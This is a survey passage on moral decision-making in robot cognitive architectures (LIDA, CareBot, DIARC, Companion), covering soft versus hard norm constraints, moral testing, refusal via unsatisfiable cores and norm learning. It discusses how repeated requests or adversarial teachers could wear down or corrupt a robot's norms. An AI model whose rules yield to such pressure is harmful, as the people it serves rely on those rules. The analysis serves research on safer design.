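1. A proposer wins the broadcast with the idea of copying the program. This activates a deliberation scheme, which writes the proposal into the workspace and starts a timer.
2. The agent already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal serves as a cue for the rule "thou shalt not steal". LIDA retrieves the rule from declarative memory, its long-term store of facts and events.
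3. An objector combines the rule with the proposal: copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this objection wins the broadcast, the timer stops and resets.
4. A supporter brings in the reply that most of the work at home would benefit the company, and the timer starts again.
5. If the timer runs out before another objection arrives, a scheme for carrying out the proposal enters action selection with high activation. The agent will then copy the program unless a crisis intervenes.

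An argument like this could continue indefinitely, so the model includes three ways to end it. Each codelet loses activation whenever its content reaches the broadcast. The timer allows slightly less time after each restart. A metacognitive process could also stop the argument and choose an option, but in 2010 the group had not implemented it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the timer first allows ten cycles and two fewer after each restart, and that the same objection always returns five cycles after a restart. The objection arrives in time after the first restart, when the timer allows eight cycles, and after the second, when it allows six. After the third, the timer allows only four, so the agent copies the software even though the objection remains unanswered.

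A moral rule in such deliberation is therefore a soft constraint, however absolute its wording. Wallach and colleagues accept that strong proposals will eventually prevail over weak objections, and that a deadline can force a decision while objections remain. They add that a strongly activated rule will outlast a weak proposal, so the agent must find a better one. This is a risk in a robot that must never do certain things, though it may describe fairly well how people decide under pressure. A designer who wants a hard constraint would have to enforce it elsewhere, for instance by omitting any scheme for the forbidden act from procedural memory.

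Rules can also become automatic. If the agent often applies the rule against stealing to software, it may learn a node for "don't copy software without a licence", linked to negative feelings. When this node is in the workspace, it inhibits the proposers, and the agent no longer considers copying. The agent can also learn from results, because LIDA creates an expectation codelet along with each selected action. This codelet becomes strongly active when the actual result differs from the predicted one, and the discrepancy strengthens or weakens the behaviour. But the agent will learn a moral lesson only if it predicted the moral outcome, and not just whether the copied program would run.

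### CareBot's four levels of constraint

Madl and Franklin limit the agent to one domain instead of tackling moral decision-making in general, so its designers need only the rules and feelings that matter there. Their example, CareBot, is a partly implemented simulation of a mobile assistant for elderly and disabled people. The assistant moves around a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet and a power socket. It fetches food, drinks and medicine, alerts caregivers when a patient shows no vital signs, and recharges itself.

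Designers can constrain such an agent at four levels. Three come from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's classification of cognitive processes, and Madl and Franklin add a noncognitive one.

| Level | What constrains the agent | Status in CareBot |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive | Limits on force, reach or speed | Present: low speed, light loads only |
| Reactive | A restricted set of actions, or emotional responses that inhibit harmful ones | Present in the design of perceptual and procedural memory |
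| Deliberative | Explicit rules, and simulation of what each option would lead to | Absent |
| Metacognitive | Checks on the rules themselves | Absent, and beyond what the LIDA software supported |

Constraints at the noncognitive level work whatever the agent decides. A slow, weak robot can do only limited damage, although it also cannot lift a patient who has fallen. At the reactive level, designers might limit the robot's arm command to small movements, so that a full swing is not an option. An emotional response could also block an action at runtime, but CareBot's reactive constraints consist of perceptual and procedural memories that suit its narrow domain.

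At the deliberative level, the agent would retrieve rules from declarative memory when they apply or when values conflict. In a dilemma, it would simulate several scenarios and choose the one that best conforms to all the rules. A metacognitive agent could in principle apply Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. It would test whether a rule is valid by simulating its application in different scenarios. Madl and Franklin consider this intractable with the available computing power and cognitive models.

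The implemented CareBot has only the two levels that need no explicit norms. In Moor's terms, this makes it closer to an implicit ethical agent than to an explicit one. It has a more elaborate attention system than a cash machine, but its good conduct, like the cash machine's, depends on what its designers built in.

### Feeding one patient while another calls

In the main example, CareBot is carrying food and has just reached patient 2, who is waiting for it, when patient 3 calls out. Two coalitions compete for the broadcast. One contains patient 2, CareBot's position next to this patient, and the goal of delivering the food. The other contains patient 3 and the call. The first coalition presumably wins, procedural memory activates the schemes that fit, and CareBot hands over the food.

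The result changes if the call is a medical emergency. A feature detector for emergencies then gives the call a much higher activation, so the second coalition wins and CareBot goes to patient 3. For example, if the food coalition has an activation of 0.7 and an ordinary call has 0.5, an emergency that adds 0.4 raises the call to 0.9 and reverses the order. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

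This behaviour is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. LIDA agents could already make decisions in a single cycle, so the example concerns working software. However, Madl and Franklin themselves use the word "presumably", and they do not report a series of runs or a rate of missed emergencies.

The detector's activations also encode the moral priority. Whoever set them has already compared the harm of late treatment with the harm of a late meal, so CareBot does not make that comparison itself. CareBot therefore depends heavily on accurate perception, which is easy in a simulation where simple detectors read descriptions of the environment from a buffer. On a real ward, the detector would have to distinguish a cry of pain from a minor complaint, and a patient having a stroke may make no sound. If the detector misses an emergency, the call competes as an ordinary one and loses to the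 food. It might still win a few cycles later, since recent percepts stay in the workspace until they decay.

### A dessert for a diabetic patient

Madl and Franklin then suppose that patient 2 is diabetic and has asked CareBot to fetch a dessert very high in sugar. The implemented robot has no information linking the dessert to harm, so it would presumably hand it over like any other food.

The simpler remedy is bottom-up. Feature detectors for sugary food pass activation to a "concern" node, and designers add a scheme to procedural memory for situations that raise concern. CareBot then alerts a caregiver or doctor instead of serving the dessert, and that person might explain the danger to the patient or suggest an alternative.

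The detector described here responds to sugar no matter who is going to eat it, so a robot built this way might call a nurse every time someone ordered cake. Designers could probably fix this with LIDA's existing parts, because the workspace can retrieve facts about individual patients, and the context of the alerting scheme could require a diabetic patient as well as concern. Even then, the reaction would sometimes be wrong, because a diabetic whose blood sugar is dangerously low needs sugar quickly, and waiting for a caregiver would delay it.

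When a robot alerts a caregiver, it passes the moral decision to a human. This only works if someone answers, and unanswered alerts would be normal for a robot in a private home. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn examines the argument that care robots could increase people's autonomy by letting them stay longer in their own homes. The argument depends on the robots not needing permanent human supervision, and she concludes that they need some ability to make moral decisions themselves.

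If nobody answers, CareBot's two main options are to respect the patient's autonomy and give him the dessert, or to protect his health and ask him to wait until a human arrives to make the final decision. To weigh them, it would need knowledge of how sugar affects diabetics. It would also need to simulate both options in the "virtual window", a part of the workspace reserved for trying out actions without performing them.

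Madl and Franklin describe this extension of the example but did not run it. IDA could deliberate about its decisions, but LIDA could not yet do so, and LIDA's virtual window was too undeveloped for the comparison.

Even a complete LIDA would not settle the conflict by itself. In the 2010 model, a proposer codelet would propose handing over the dessert, a supporter would back this because the patient asked for it, and an objector would object because he has diabetes. The outcome would depend on how strongly each codelet was activated, and neither paper specifies how strong respect for autonomy should be relative to health. With the same architecture, one designer could build a robot that serves the dessert and another could build one that withholds it. A patient who kept repeating his request might also eventually overcome the objection, if each repetition restarted the timer with a shorter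 duration.

When the robot asks the patient to wait, it also overrides his wishes until someone comes. That might take ten minutes or a whole weekend, and the proposal sets no limit on the wait.

### Building the agent with moral tests

Designers can start before settling all such conflicts. Powers (2011), in *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints*, proposes adapting an agent's constraints step by step as it gains morally relevant abilities, which allows progress despite limited knowledge of ethics and engineering. Madl and Franklin adopt this approach. They would begin with a few basic behaviours whose consequences are well understood, test the system, and then add, change or remove constraints as needed.

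They combine this with test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests for a feature before the feature itself and rerun every test after each change. A moral test simulates a situation and defines acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. If the robot detects a person falling, the acceptable outcomes are calling for help immediately, checking for vital signs and injuries, and calling an ambulance if necessary. Developers might later add an action that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot then leaves for the charger during the falling test, the test fails, and the developers know they have to constrain the new action.

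The tests could also run while the robot is in use. If one failed, whether because of a malfunction or because newly learned behaviour interfered with the moral rules, a mechanism like a dead man's switch would turn the robot off immediately. Madl and Franklin suggest drawing a large set of tests from legal cases and the real-world case studies in UNESCO's bioethics teaching materials.

Passing these tests shows that the agent produces acceptable outcomes in the situations the developers wrote down. The tests also protect well against changes that break previously correct behaviour. How much they show about other situations depends on how the developers chose them. If the tests were a random sample of the situations the robot will meet, and it passed all *n*, the developers could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 3/*n*. For 300 tests, this is 1%, which would still allow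 one failure a day in a robot that makes a hundred morally relevant decisions daily. In practice the sample is not random, because developers write tests for cases they have thought of or that have reached a court, and the worst failures may occur in cases that nobody has considered.

Combinations of familiar cases are one likely source of such failures. CareBot might pass the dessert and falling tests but still do badly when the diabetic patient falls while CareBot is waiting for a caregiver to answer. An agent that acts for the wrong reason can also pass a test that checks only outcomes. A robot that calls for help because it heard a loud thud will pass the falling test, but it may ignore a patient who slides quietly to the floor.

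The test designer also has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. This is easy in the fall case. In the dessert case, when no caregiver is available, the designer has to choose between autonomy and health before writing the test. Legal cases can help because a court has already heard both sides, but conduct that the law permits may still fall short of good care.

Automatic shutdown can be dangerous too, since a robot that switches off while helping a patient to stand could do more harm than the fault that triggered the shutdown. For some failures, it might be safer for the robot to finish its current movement, stop learning and call a person. Madl and Franklin report no results from a set of moral tests or from the shutdown mechanism, so both remain proposals.

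### The cost of considering many people

Simulation can require a lot of computation when an action affects several people. To follow a utilitarian rule, a LIDA agent would have to represent the positive feelings of everyone involved in each option and weigh them against each other. It would estimate these feelings with a theory of mind (another term for mindreading), which was only a proposal for LIDA. The amount of computation can grow very quickly with the number of people. If each person might react to an action in one of two ways, ten people produce 1,024 possible combinations of reactions, and twenty produce more than a million.

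Madl and Franklin would therefore limit both the number of people in the simulation and the time it may take. When a dilemma exceeds the limit, bottom-up values take over. This keeps the robot from freezing. But it also means the robot would calculate carefully about one patient's dessert and rely on built-in feelings when a fire threatened the whole ward, even though the number of people affected matters much more in the fire.

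Wallach and colleagues have similar doubts about whether LIDA's way of testing scenarios will scale up to complex ones. They also ask whether proposers and objectors are too simple to capture real conflicts between rules, and whether a symbol for a feeling can influence a decision in the same way as the feeling itself. Madl and Franklin conclude that LIDA, like most cognitive architectures, is still far from an adequate basis for human-like ethics, though they think it can contribute to constrained systems for robots.

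Franklin's group, the Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), has since built some of the missing parts. Kugele implemented mental imagery and reasoning by simulation in LIDA and tried them in an agent that performs mental rotation, the task of judging whether two shapes match when one is turned. The dessert decision also needs internal simulation, but predicting how a sugary meal will affect a patient is much harder than rotating a shape. The group lists its papers up to 2023, and no title after the CareBot chapter concerns moral decisions.

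## DIARC: robots that refuse commands on moral grounds

DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition) is a cognitive architecture for robots developed by Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. A group at the Colorado School of Mines has added several of its moral mechanisms. Researchers who work with DIARC have mostly treated norms as hard constraints, whereas in a LIDA agent even an absolute rule works as a soft constraint. If a DIARC robot cannot carry out a command without breaking a norm, it should refuse and ideally say why.

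### Components and a goal manager

DIARC consists of separate programs, called components, that run in parallel and exchange messages. One recognises speech, another interprets camera images, and another moves the body. Each component registers the actions it makes possible, and components can join or leave while the robot is running. If the camera component crashes, the robot can no longer take pictures, but it can still talk and drive.

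A spoken command passes through a chain of language components. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula. A pragmatics component infers what the speaker wants, so the robot treats "Can you get the ball?" as a request rather than a question about its abilities. Reference resolution determines which ball the speaker means. A dialogue manager can then pass the result on as a goal.

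The goal manager receives these goals, ranks them by priority and chooses actions to achieve them. In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) describe it as the central executive of DIARC's high-level cognition, which is why they attached their moral reasoning to it.

### Refusing to walk off an edge

DIARC robots could refuse some commands before this. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that a command has to meet before a robot accepts it:

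1. The robot knows how to do what the person wants.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do it.
5. Doing it violates no normative principle.

Most earlier robots needed only excuses of ignorance or inability. Briggs and Scheutz handle social role and normative principle with one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

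An agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and has no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from roles, so the robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. Permission comes from a single principle, which allows any agent to leave φ undone if φ might harm any agent, including the robot.

In standard deontic logic, the second condition would be redundant, because an obligation to do φ already implies that leaving φ undone is not permitted. But Briggs and Scheutz derive the obligation and the permission from different facts, so a robot can conclude both that it is obligated to do φ and that it is permitted not to. In that case, the permission overrides the obligation and the robot refuses.

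In one demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood near the edge of a raised surface. It sat down and stood up when told to. When the person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, the action failed, and the robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the command. By now the robot had stored the fact that there was no support, so the harm principle applied, and it answered that walking forward was unsafe. The robot therefore based its first refusal on a failed safety check and only its second on a norm. The person then promised to catch the robot. It accepted this as an exception to the harm principle and walked forward when told to again.

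The exception makes the robot more useful, but it also means a false promise could make the robot walk off the edge. The demonstration does not cover that case. Briggs and Scheutz present it as a proof of concept, and the robot's explanations partly depended on hand-written cases for each kind of failure.

### What a list of forbidden actions misses

*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes a first attempt to build moral checks into how a robot executes actions. The system detects some norm violations and consults an ethical reasoner in dilemmas where every action breaks a norm. It also records what the robot did so that the robot can justify its actions afterwards.

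Jackson and colleagues write that the goal manager had rudimentary moral capabilities before their work. Designers gave it a list of forbidden actions and states, and it would never take a listed action or one that it knew would directly cause a listed state.

This check ignores context. If "take a picture" is on the list, the robot is never allowed to take pictures, and if it is not, the robot is allowed to photograph people in a washroom. Designers could in principle list a combined state, such as having taken a picture while in a washroom, but this was impractical because the robot could not continuously determine its context from its sensors.

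The check also covers only the next action. The goal manager takes any permitted action that makes progress towards its goal, and that action may leave the robot needing a forbidden one later. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a patient to the bathroom, but the robot is forbidden to enter bathrooms. It is permitted to help the patient out of bed and walk her down the corridor, so it finds the problem only at the bathroom door, with an unsteady patient on its arm. It would have done less harm by refusing at the start.

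*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different remedy for the problem of context. Before each action, the robot would compare its situation with up to three similar ones in memory and check whether the most similar one involved a moral violation. In the paper's example, a kitchen robot is about to bring a knife to someone whose back is turned. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is a situation in which a person comes up behind someone and hits them with a baseball bat. The robot therefore changes its plan and calls out a warning first. The closest match is now a situation in which a cook warns others while passing behind them with a hot saucepan. That is acceptable, so the robot goes ahead.

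Analogy can handle situations for which nobody has written a rule, but the margin in the example is small. The next closest match was a story about a person surprising someone from behind with flowers, which scored 0.4285. If that story had scored 0.02 higher, the robot would have approached from behind with the knife and said nothing. The robot also compares each action separately before taking it, so it could start a plan that it would later have to abandon.

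### Norms as constraints on a plan

Jackson and colleagues deal with both gaps by having the robot plan the whole task before it starts, under norms that depend on context. They write a norm as

C ⇒ op(*x*),

where C is a context, *x* is a set of states or actions, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". To use a norm in planning, they translate it into a condition on every step *k* of the plan:

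- C ⇒ forbidden(*x*) becomes: for all *k*, ¬(C⟨*k*⟩ ∧ *x*⟨*k*⟩). At no step do C and *x* both hold.
- C ⇒ obligated(*x*) becomes: for all *k*, ¬(C⟨*k*⟩ ∧ ¬*x*⟨*k*⟩). At no step does C hold without *x*.

They give no such condition for permission, and the planner needs none if anything not forbidden by a norm is permitted. But designers then have to write every exception to a prohibition into its context. For example, the norm that keeps the linen robot out of patients' rooms would need the context "no alarm is sounding inside".

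The definition requires an obligation to hold at every step of a plan, including step 0. Suppose a norm obligates the robot to have called a nurse whenever a patient is on the floor. If the robot has just found a patient there, it has not yet called anyone, so the condition fails at step 0 and no plan can satisfy it, even one that calls a nurse immediately. The definition suits conditions that must stay true throughout, such as a door being closed. For a duty to respond to an event, designers would have to add a deadline, which PDDL3, the planning language they use, can express.

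The planner turns the problem into one Boolean formula, a combination of true-or-false variables. Each fact and each action has a variable at each step, for example "the robot is in the corridor at step 2". Some parts of the formula fix the initial situation and the goal. Others connect the steps. For example, if the robot takes a picture at a given step, the action's preconditions must hold at that step and its effects must hold afterwards. Each norm adds its condition at every step. A program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, the plan consists of the actions whose variables are true.

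Any plan this process produces obeys all the norms at every step, because the solver cannot trade a norm off against a benefit. This guarantee applies only to the robot's description of the world. If the description doesn't include the fact that moving an old vase may break it, the solver treats a plan that moves the vase as satisfying a norm against breaking things.

The goal manager supplies most of the planner's input. When a component joins DIARC, the goal manager adds the component's actions, with their preconditions and effects, and removes them when the component leaves. The goal manager also updates the known objects, the current situation and the goal before each new plan. Human operators write the norms and their contexts in advance, although the planner's interface would let DIARC components add norms they had learned.

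### How the robot recognises the context

A norm about washrooms is useful only if the robot can tell when it is in one. Jackson and colleagues limit contexts to places and recognise them with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The sensor produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the robot. Software divides the cloud into small cubes and extracts several kinds of features from each. During training, it learns how much weight to give each cube and each kind of feature. It can then label the place as, for instance, a corridor or a classroom.

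LiDAR works in poor light and in all directions, so people standing in front of the robot are less of a problem than for a camera. The goal manager uses the label to add a fact such as in(corridor) to the initial situation.

The norm then depends entirely on the label. If the software mistakes a washroom for a lab, the planner produces a plan to take pictures there, and no later step catches the error. Place is also only part of what people usually mean by context. A study room where someone is changing a bandage calls for much the same privacy as a washroom, but its walls and furniture are the same as on any other day.

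### A refusal in the washroom

The example that Jackson and colleagues work through is a command to report who is in a room. The robot knows three relevant actions. To report the occupants, it first needs a picture of the room. To take the picture, it first has to make a noise that gets people's attention. Making the noise has no preconditions. The only norm forbids taking a picture in a washroom. If a person gives the command there, the process runs as follows:

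1. The language components turn the command into the goal of having reported the occupants.
2. The place recogniser labels the room "washroom", and the goal manager adds in(washroom) to the initial situation.
3. The goal manager sends the goal and the situation to the planner, which already has the three actions and the norm.
4. The solver looks for a plan. Without the norm it would find one: noise, picture, report. With the norm it finds none.
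5. The planner returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of conditions that cannot all be true together.
6. The goal manager can use the core to identify the reason for a refusal.

Four conditions, with step numbers omitted, are enough to show how the core works. Let R mean that the robot has reported the occupants, P that it has taken a picture, and W that it is in the washroom.

- R (the goal)
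- ¬R ∨ P (no report without a picture)
- W (the current place)
- ¬W ∨ ¬P (the norm)

The goal and the need for a picture together imply P, but the place and the norm together imply ¬P. These four conditions form a minimal core, because if any one is dropped, the other three can all be true. The rule that a picture requires a noise is not in the core, because removing that rule would not make a plan possible. A good refusal should also leave out such irrelevant facts.

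A core also shows whether a refusal is moral. If the core contains a norm as well as actions, the robot could do the task but is not allowed to. If the robot cannot do the task because its camera has failed, the core contains the goal and the need for a picture but no norm.

However, a problem can have several minimal cores, and the solver can show that there is no plan by finding just one. If someone asks a robot with a broken camera to take a picture in a washroom, the solver might find the core about the camera. The robot could then truthfully answer that its camera was not working, and the person might reasonably conclude that it would otherwise have taken the picture.

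### What the validation covered

Jackson and colleagues tested the system on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms, in a university building. They gave the robot the same command in four contexts (a corridor, a lab, a washroom and a study room). The planner returned the three-step plan in every context except the washroom, where it returned a core showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. Jackson and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each case, and they did not compare the system with any other.

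The robot did not carry out the plans. The researchers played back point clouds they had recorded earlier, to avoid gatherings of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot also did not speak its refusal, because the researchers left turning a core into a sentence to future work. The result shows that the parts work together on one norm and one plan. The researchers did not report an error rate for place recognition or show how planning time grows with the number of norms and the length of the task.

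The norm in this test also has a flaw that four separate commands could not reveal. Jackson and colleagues encoded it as a ban on any state in which the robot has taken a picture and is in the washroom. The first condition normally stays true for the rest of the plan, so the planner would reject a harmless request to photograph the corridor and then check the washroom for leaks. Designers who noticed the problem could fix it by banning the act of taking a picture in the washroom.

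### Two duties and no plan

Hard constraints fail in a different way when norms conflict. Suppose a hospital robot has two norms:

- When a patient is on the floor (F), the robot is obligated to sound its alarm (S).
- On a ward at night (N), the robot is obligated to keep its alarm silent (¬S).

The robot can do other things while the alarm sounds, and it can easily obey either norm alone. One night it finds a patient on the floor of a ward, so F (a patient is on the floor) and N (it is night) are both true. The first norm, ¬(F ∧ ¬S), then requires the alarm to sound (S), while the second, ¬(N ∧ S), requires it to stay silent (¬S). No value of S satisfies both norms, so the planner returns an unsatisfiable core made up of the two norms and the two facts.

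The goal is not in that core, so the planner would fail in the same way for any other goal. If the patient asked for a blanket, the robot could not plan to fetch it, even though doing so conflicts with neither norm. Doing nothing would break the first norm, because the robot would be silent. An ordinary refusal leaves the robot in a permissible state, but no such state exists here.

Designers can resolve a conflict they foresee by changing the context in which a norm applies, such as by limiting the duty of silence to nights when no patient is on the floor. But with 20 norms there are 190 pairs to check, and some conflicts will involve three or more norms. In the doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) acknowledges that a robot may be unable to satisfy all its norms and mentions alternatives that allow degrees of compliance. The 2015 system by Scheutz and colleagues at least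 included an ethical reasoner for dilemmas, which the robot consults when it cannot avoid a violation.

### Questions that come before the moral check

A robot with good norms can still mislead people about those norms if one of its components speaks before the goal manager has checked the command. In DIARC, this happened with requests for clarification. When a person's words could refer to more than one thing, the robot immediately asked which one the person meant. It considered whether the action was permissible only after it had the answer.

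In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) imagine a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students, Alice and Bob. The robot asks which one the person means. When the person says Alice, the robot replies that punching Alice is forbidden. But by asking, it has already implied that it would punch one of them, and its reply leaves open whether it would punch Bob. Jackson and Williams explain this with Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information, and only as much as they need. A robot that will refuse in either case has no use for the answer, so people assume it is asking because it might comply.

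Jackson's thesis reports two experiments on the effects of such questions, both with US participants recruited online. In the first, 60 people read about a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" and two important laboratory computers. On seven-point scales, they rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and whether the robot would think so. Then 31 imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The other 29 imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

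The second experiment used videos in which a person told Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, either to knock over a computer or to inspect one. After excluding two people who failed an attention check, Jackson analysed 58 participants, 29 in each group. In both experiments, ratings of permissibility rose more among people who had encountered the harmful question. They thought the robot more willing to do damage and judged the damage more permissible themselves. In the video experiment, each difference was about one standard deviation, conventionally a large effect.

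It is less clear that the robot's question caused the change. Only one group had heard a person ask for something destructive, so the request alone might have persuaded people there was a good reason for it. Jackson acknowledges this and suggests that a future experiment could take the first ratings after the request but before the robot's question.

### Checking every interpretation first

Jackson and Williams changed the order of the steps. When a command is ambiguous, DIARC now makes a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world for each possible interpretation and simulates carrying it out. The simulation applies the known preconditions and effects of actions, without any physics. An interpretation fails if it requires a forbidden action or state, or if the robot would be unable to carry it out. The response depends on how many interpretations are left:

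- If several are left, the robot asks which of them the person meant and does not mention the others.
- If one is left, the robot says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and starts.
- If none is left, the robot explains for each interpretation why it cannot comply.

They demonstrated all three responses with a simulated robot that was forbidden to destroy anything or to fetch a fragile vase. When told to get "the notebook", it asked which one, because there were two. When told to destroy the notebook, it said it could not destroy either one because destroying is forbidden. When told to get "the vase", it said it would get the plastic one.

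It is charitable to assume that the person meant the permissible vase, since people do sometimes give robots malicious commands. The assumption cannot lead the robot to do something it knows is forbidden, because the robot has already checked that the remaining interpretation is permissible. The assumption can still be wrong, for example if the person meant a third vase that the robot has not seen. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot ask for confirmation when such a mistake would have serious consequences.

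They then tested the new behaviour on people. Eighty-one participants each watched one of two videos, and the analysis includes the 80 who passed an attention check. In both videos, a man alone in an office tells Pepper to steal "the cash box" for him. In the control video, Pepper asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the other, Pepper says that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

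Participants rated the refusing robot as more intelligent and its response as more appropriate. They also rated the theft as less permissible, both in their own view and in what they took to be the robot's view. The table shows how strong the evidence is for both effects on permissibility in all three experiments. A Bayes factor of 100 means the data are 100 times more probable if the predicted difference exists than if it does not.

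| Experiment | People analysed | What the robot said | Bayes factor: people's own view | Bayes factor: the robot's supposed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dialogue | 60 | Question about destroying or inspecting a computer | 107 | 9,398 |
| Video | 58 | Question about knocking over or inspecting a computer | 310 | 331 |
| Video, new method | 80 | Question about stealing or refusal to steal | 18.7 | 12,924 |

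In the last experiment both groups heard the same request, so the request alone cannot explain the difference. But one robot asked a question and the other refused, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. Jackson and Williams claim only that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it. The control video also ends before the older system would have refused, so its viewers never learned that the robot would not steal. Jackson and Williams expect that showing this refusal would narrow the gap without closing it, but they did not test this.

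All three online experiments measured only what people said immediately after a short text or video, not how they behaved or whether the effect lasted.

The method takes a lot of computation when a command is very vague. "Take the thing to the place" might have thousands of interpretations in a cluttered building, too many to simulate and far too many to list in a reply. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot could check and mention two or three likely ones, or say which words it did not understand.

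The wording of refusals also needs work. Pepper gave the same reason twice, once for each box, when "I cannot steal because it is forbidden" would have been enough. But such a general answer would be misleading for an action that is forbidden only in some places. A robot that says in the washroom that it cannot take pictures will seem to contradict itself when it takes them in the corridor. Jackson and Williams expect the norm-aware planner to help because it can identify the particular actions, norms and contexts that block a command. Jackson's thesis also presents evidence that a refusal's politeness should depend on how serious the violation is, but an unsatisfiable core contains no information about seriousness.

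## Learning norms from people

Human operators write a DIARC robot's norms in advance. But a hospital ward has more norms than anyone could write down, and they change as staff come and go, so a robot would benefit from learning some of them from the people around it. However, a robot that copies what people say or do will copy bad norms as readily as good ones, so it could learn every norm of the ward perfectly and still fail the normative design goal.

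### What a norm-competent agent needs

Malle, Bello and Scheutz set out what such learning would take in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it without demanding it of each other.

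The agent has to store each norm with its type, its context and two numbers. The first estimates how many people comply, and the second measures how strongly the community demands compliance, from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). When norms conflict, the agent should minimise the total penalty for its violations, with larger penalties for stronger norms. A robot that found a patient on the floor at night could then break the weaker norm of silence, whereas DIARC's planner would return no plan.

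A norm's type determines what it does in planning. Prescriptions create goals, prohibitions stop the agent from pursuing a goal, and permissions confirm goals the agent already has.

The agent also has to activate the right norms at the right time. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, 95% of the norms people named were specific to one scene. An agent might first recognise the scene and load its norms, or individual features, such as someone giving a speech, might each trigger their own norms. Checking every possible action against every norm could take far too much computation, so the paper recommends robots that work in a limited domain, such as a nursing home.

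For learning, the paper distinguishes four kinds of evidence, all of them incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | The norm itself and, through the wording, its strength | People seldom state norms, and they leave the context vague |
| Other people's behaviour | How many people follow a prescription | Obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to observe |
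| Consequences of behaviour | A likely norm, if an act costs the person something or benefits others | The agent has to infer goals and imagine what the person could have done instead |
| Approval and disapproval | A broken prohibition and how serious the breach was | People rarely praise ordinary compliance |

Malle, Bello and Scheutz conclude that the safest design combines built-in norms with the ability to learn new ones and update old ones. They know that some teachers will try to corrupt the agent, and they trust the community to make up for them. This may work when bad teachers are a minority. But if most of a community practises and demands something cruel, the cruelty is a norm by the paper's definition, and a competent agent ought to learn it. The built-in norms could still block it, but they leave it to scientists to identify those norms for a given role and community. Scientists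 can find out which norms a community has without settling whether those norms are good.

### How testimony becomes evidence

Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University, which also built MoralDM, has worked on this problem in Companion, a cognitive architecture with a reasoner, a planner, an English language system and a knowledge base of nearly a million facts. In *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, Olson and Forbus start from Malle's definition of a norm but separate what people should do from what they often do. They represent a norm as a frame with slots for a behaviour and its context, evaluation and prevalence.

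Their later system ignores prevalence and learns only the evaluation, which can be obligatory, optional or impermissible. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, treat each statement about a norm as uncertain evidence and combine the statements with Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of subjective probability. The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers. If a speaker says that an act is obligatory and the system considers the speaker 90% reliable, it assigns

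- 0.9 to {obligatory};
- 0.1 to {obligatory, optional, impermissible}.

The 0.1 represents ignorance, so it does not count against the speaker's claim. Dempster's rule then combines two pieces of evidence, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

*m*(*C*) = Σ *m*₁(*A*) · *m*₂(*B*) / (1 − *K*), summing over all *A* and *B* whose overlap is *C*.

*K* is the sum of the products for pairs that don't overlap. It measures the contradictory evidence, which the rule discards. For each answer, the system computes a lower limit (the mass that directly supports it) and an upper limit (all the mass compatible with it). It accepts the answer if the average of the two limits is at least 0.9.

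Suppose that four members of the night staff teach a hospital robot what to do with patients who wander the corridors. Three say that it must shove them back into their rooms, and one says that it must not. If each is 90% reliable, the three who agree produce a mass of 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 for "obligatory" and leave 0.001 unassigned. Adding the fourth gives

- obligatory: 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999;
- impermissible: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009;
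- unassigned: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001;
- contradictory: 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991.

The rule discards the contradictory mass and divides the rest by 0.1009. The limits for "obligatory" are then about 0.990 and 0.991, so the robot believes that shoving patients is obligatory, and the objector has almost no effect. With equally reliable speakers and these settings, a majority of one always prevails, since even three against two gives an average of 0.91.

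### What the axioms do

Olson and Forbus distinguish an agent's normative beliefs, which record what other people think, from its normative knowledge, which it can prove from built-in moral axioms and facts about the world. The agent adopts whatever it knows and relies on a belief only where it has no knowledge.

The 2023 system has five axioms. Four forbid harming an agent, hindering freedom, acting unfairly and hindering access to resources, and one makes it obligatory to help. Prohibitions spread to more specific acts:

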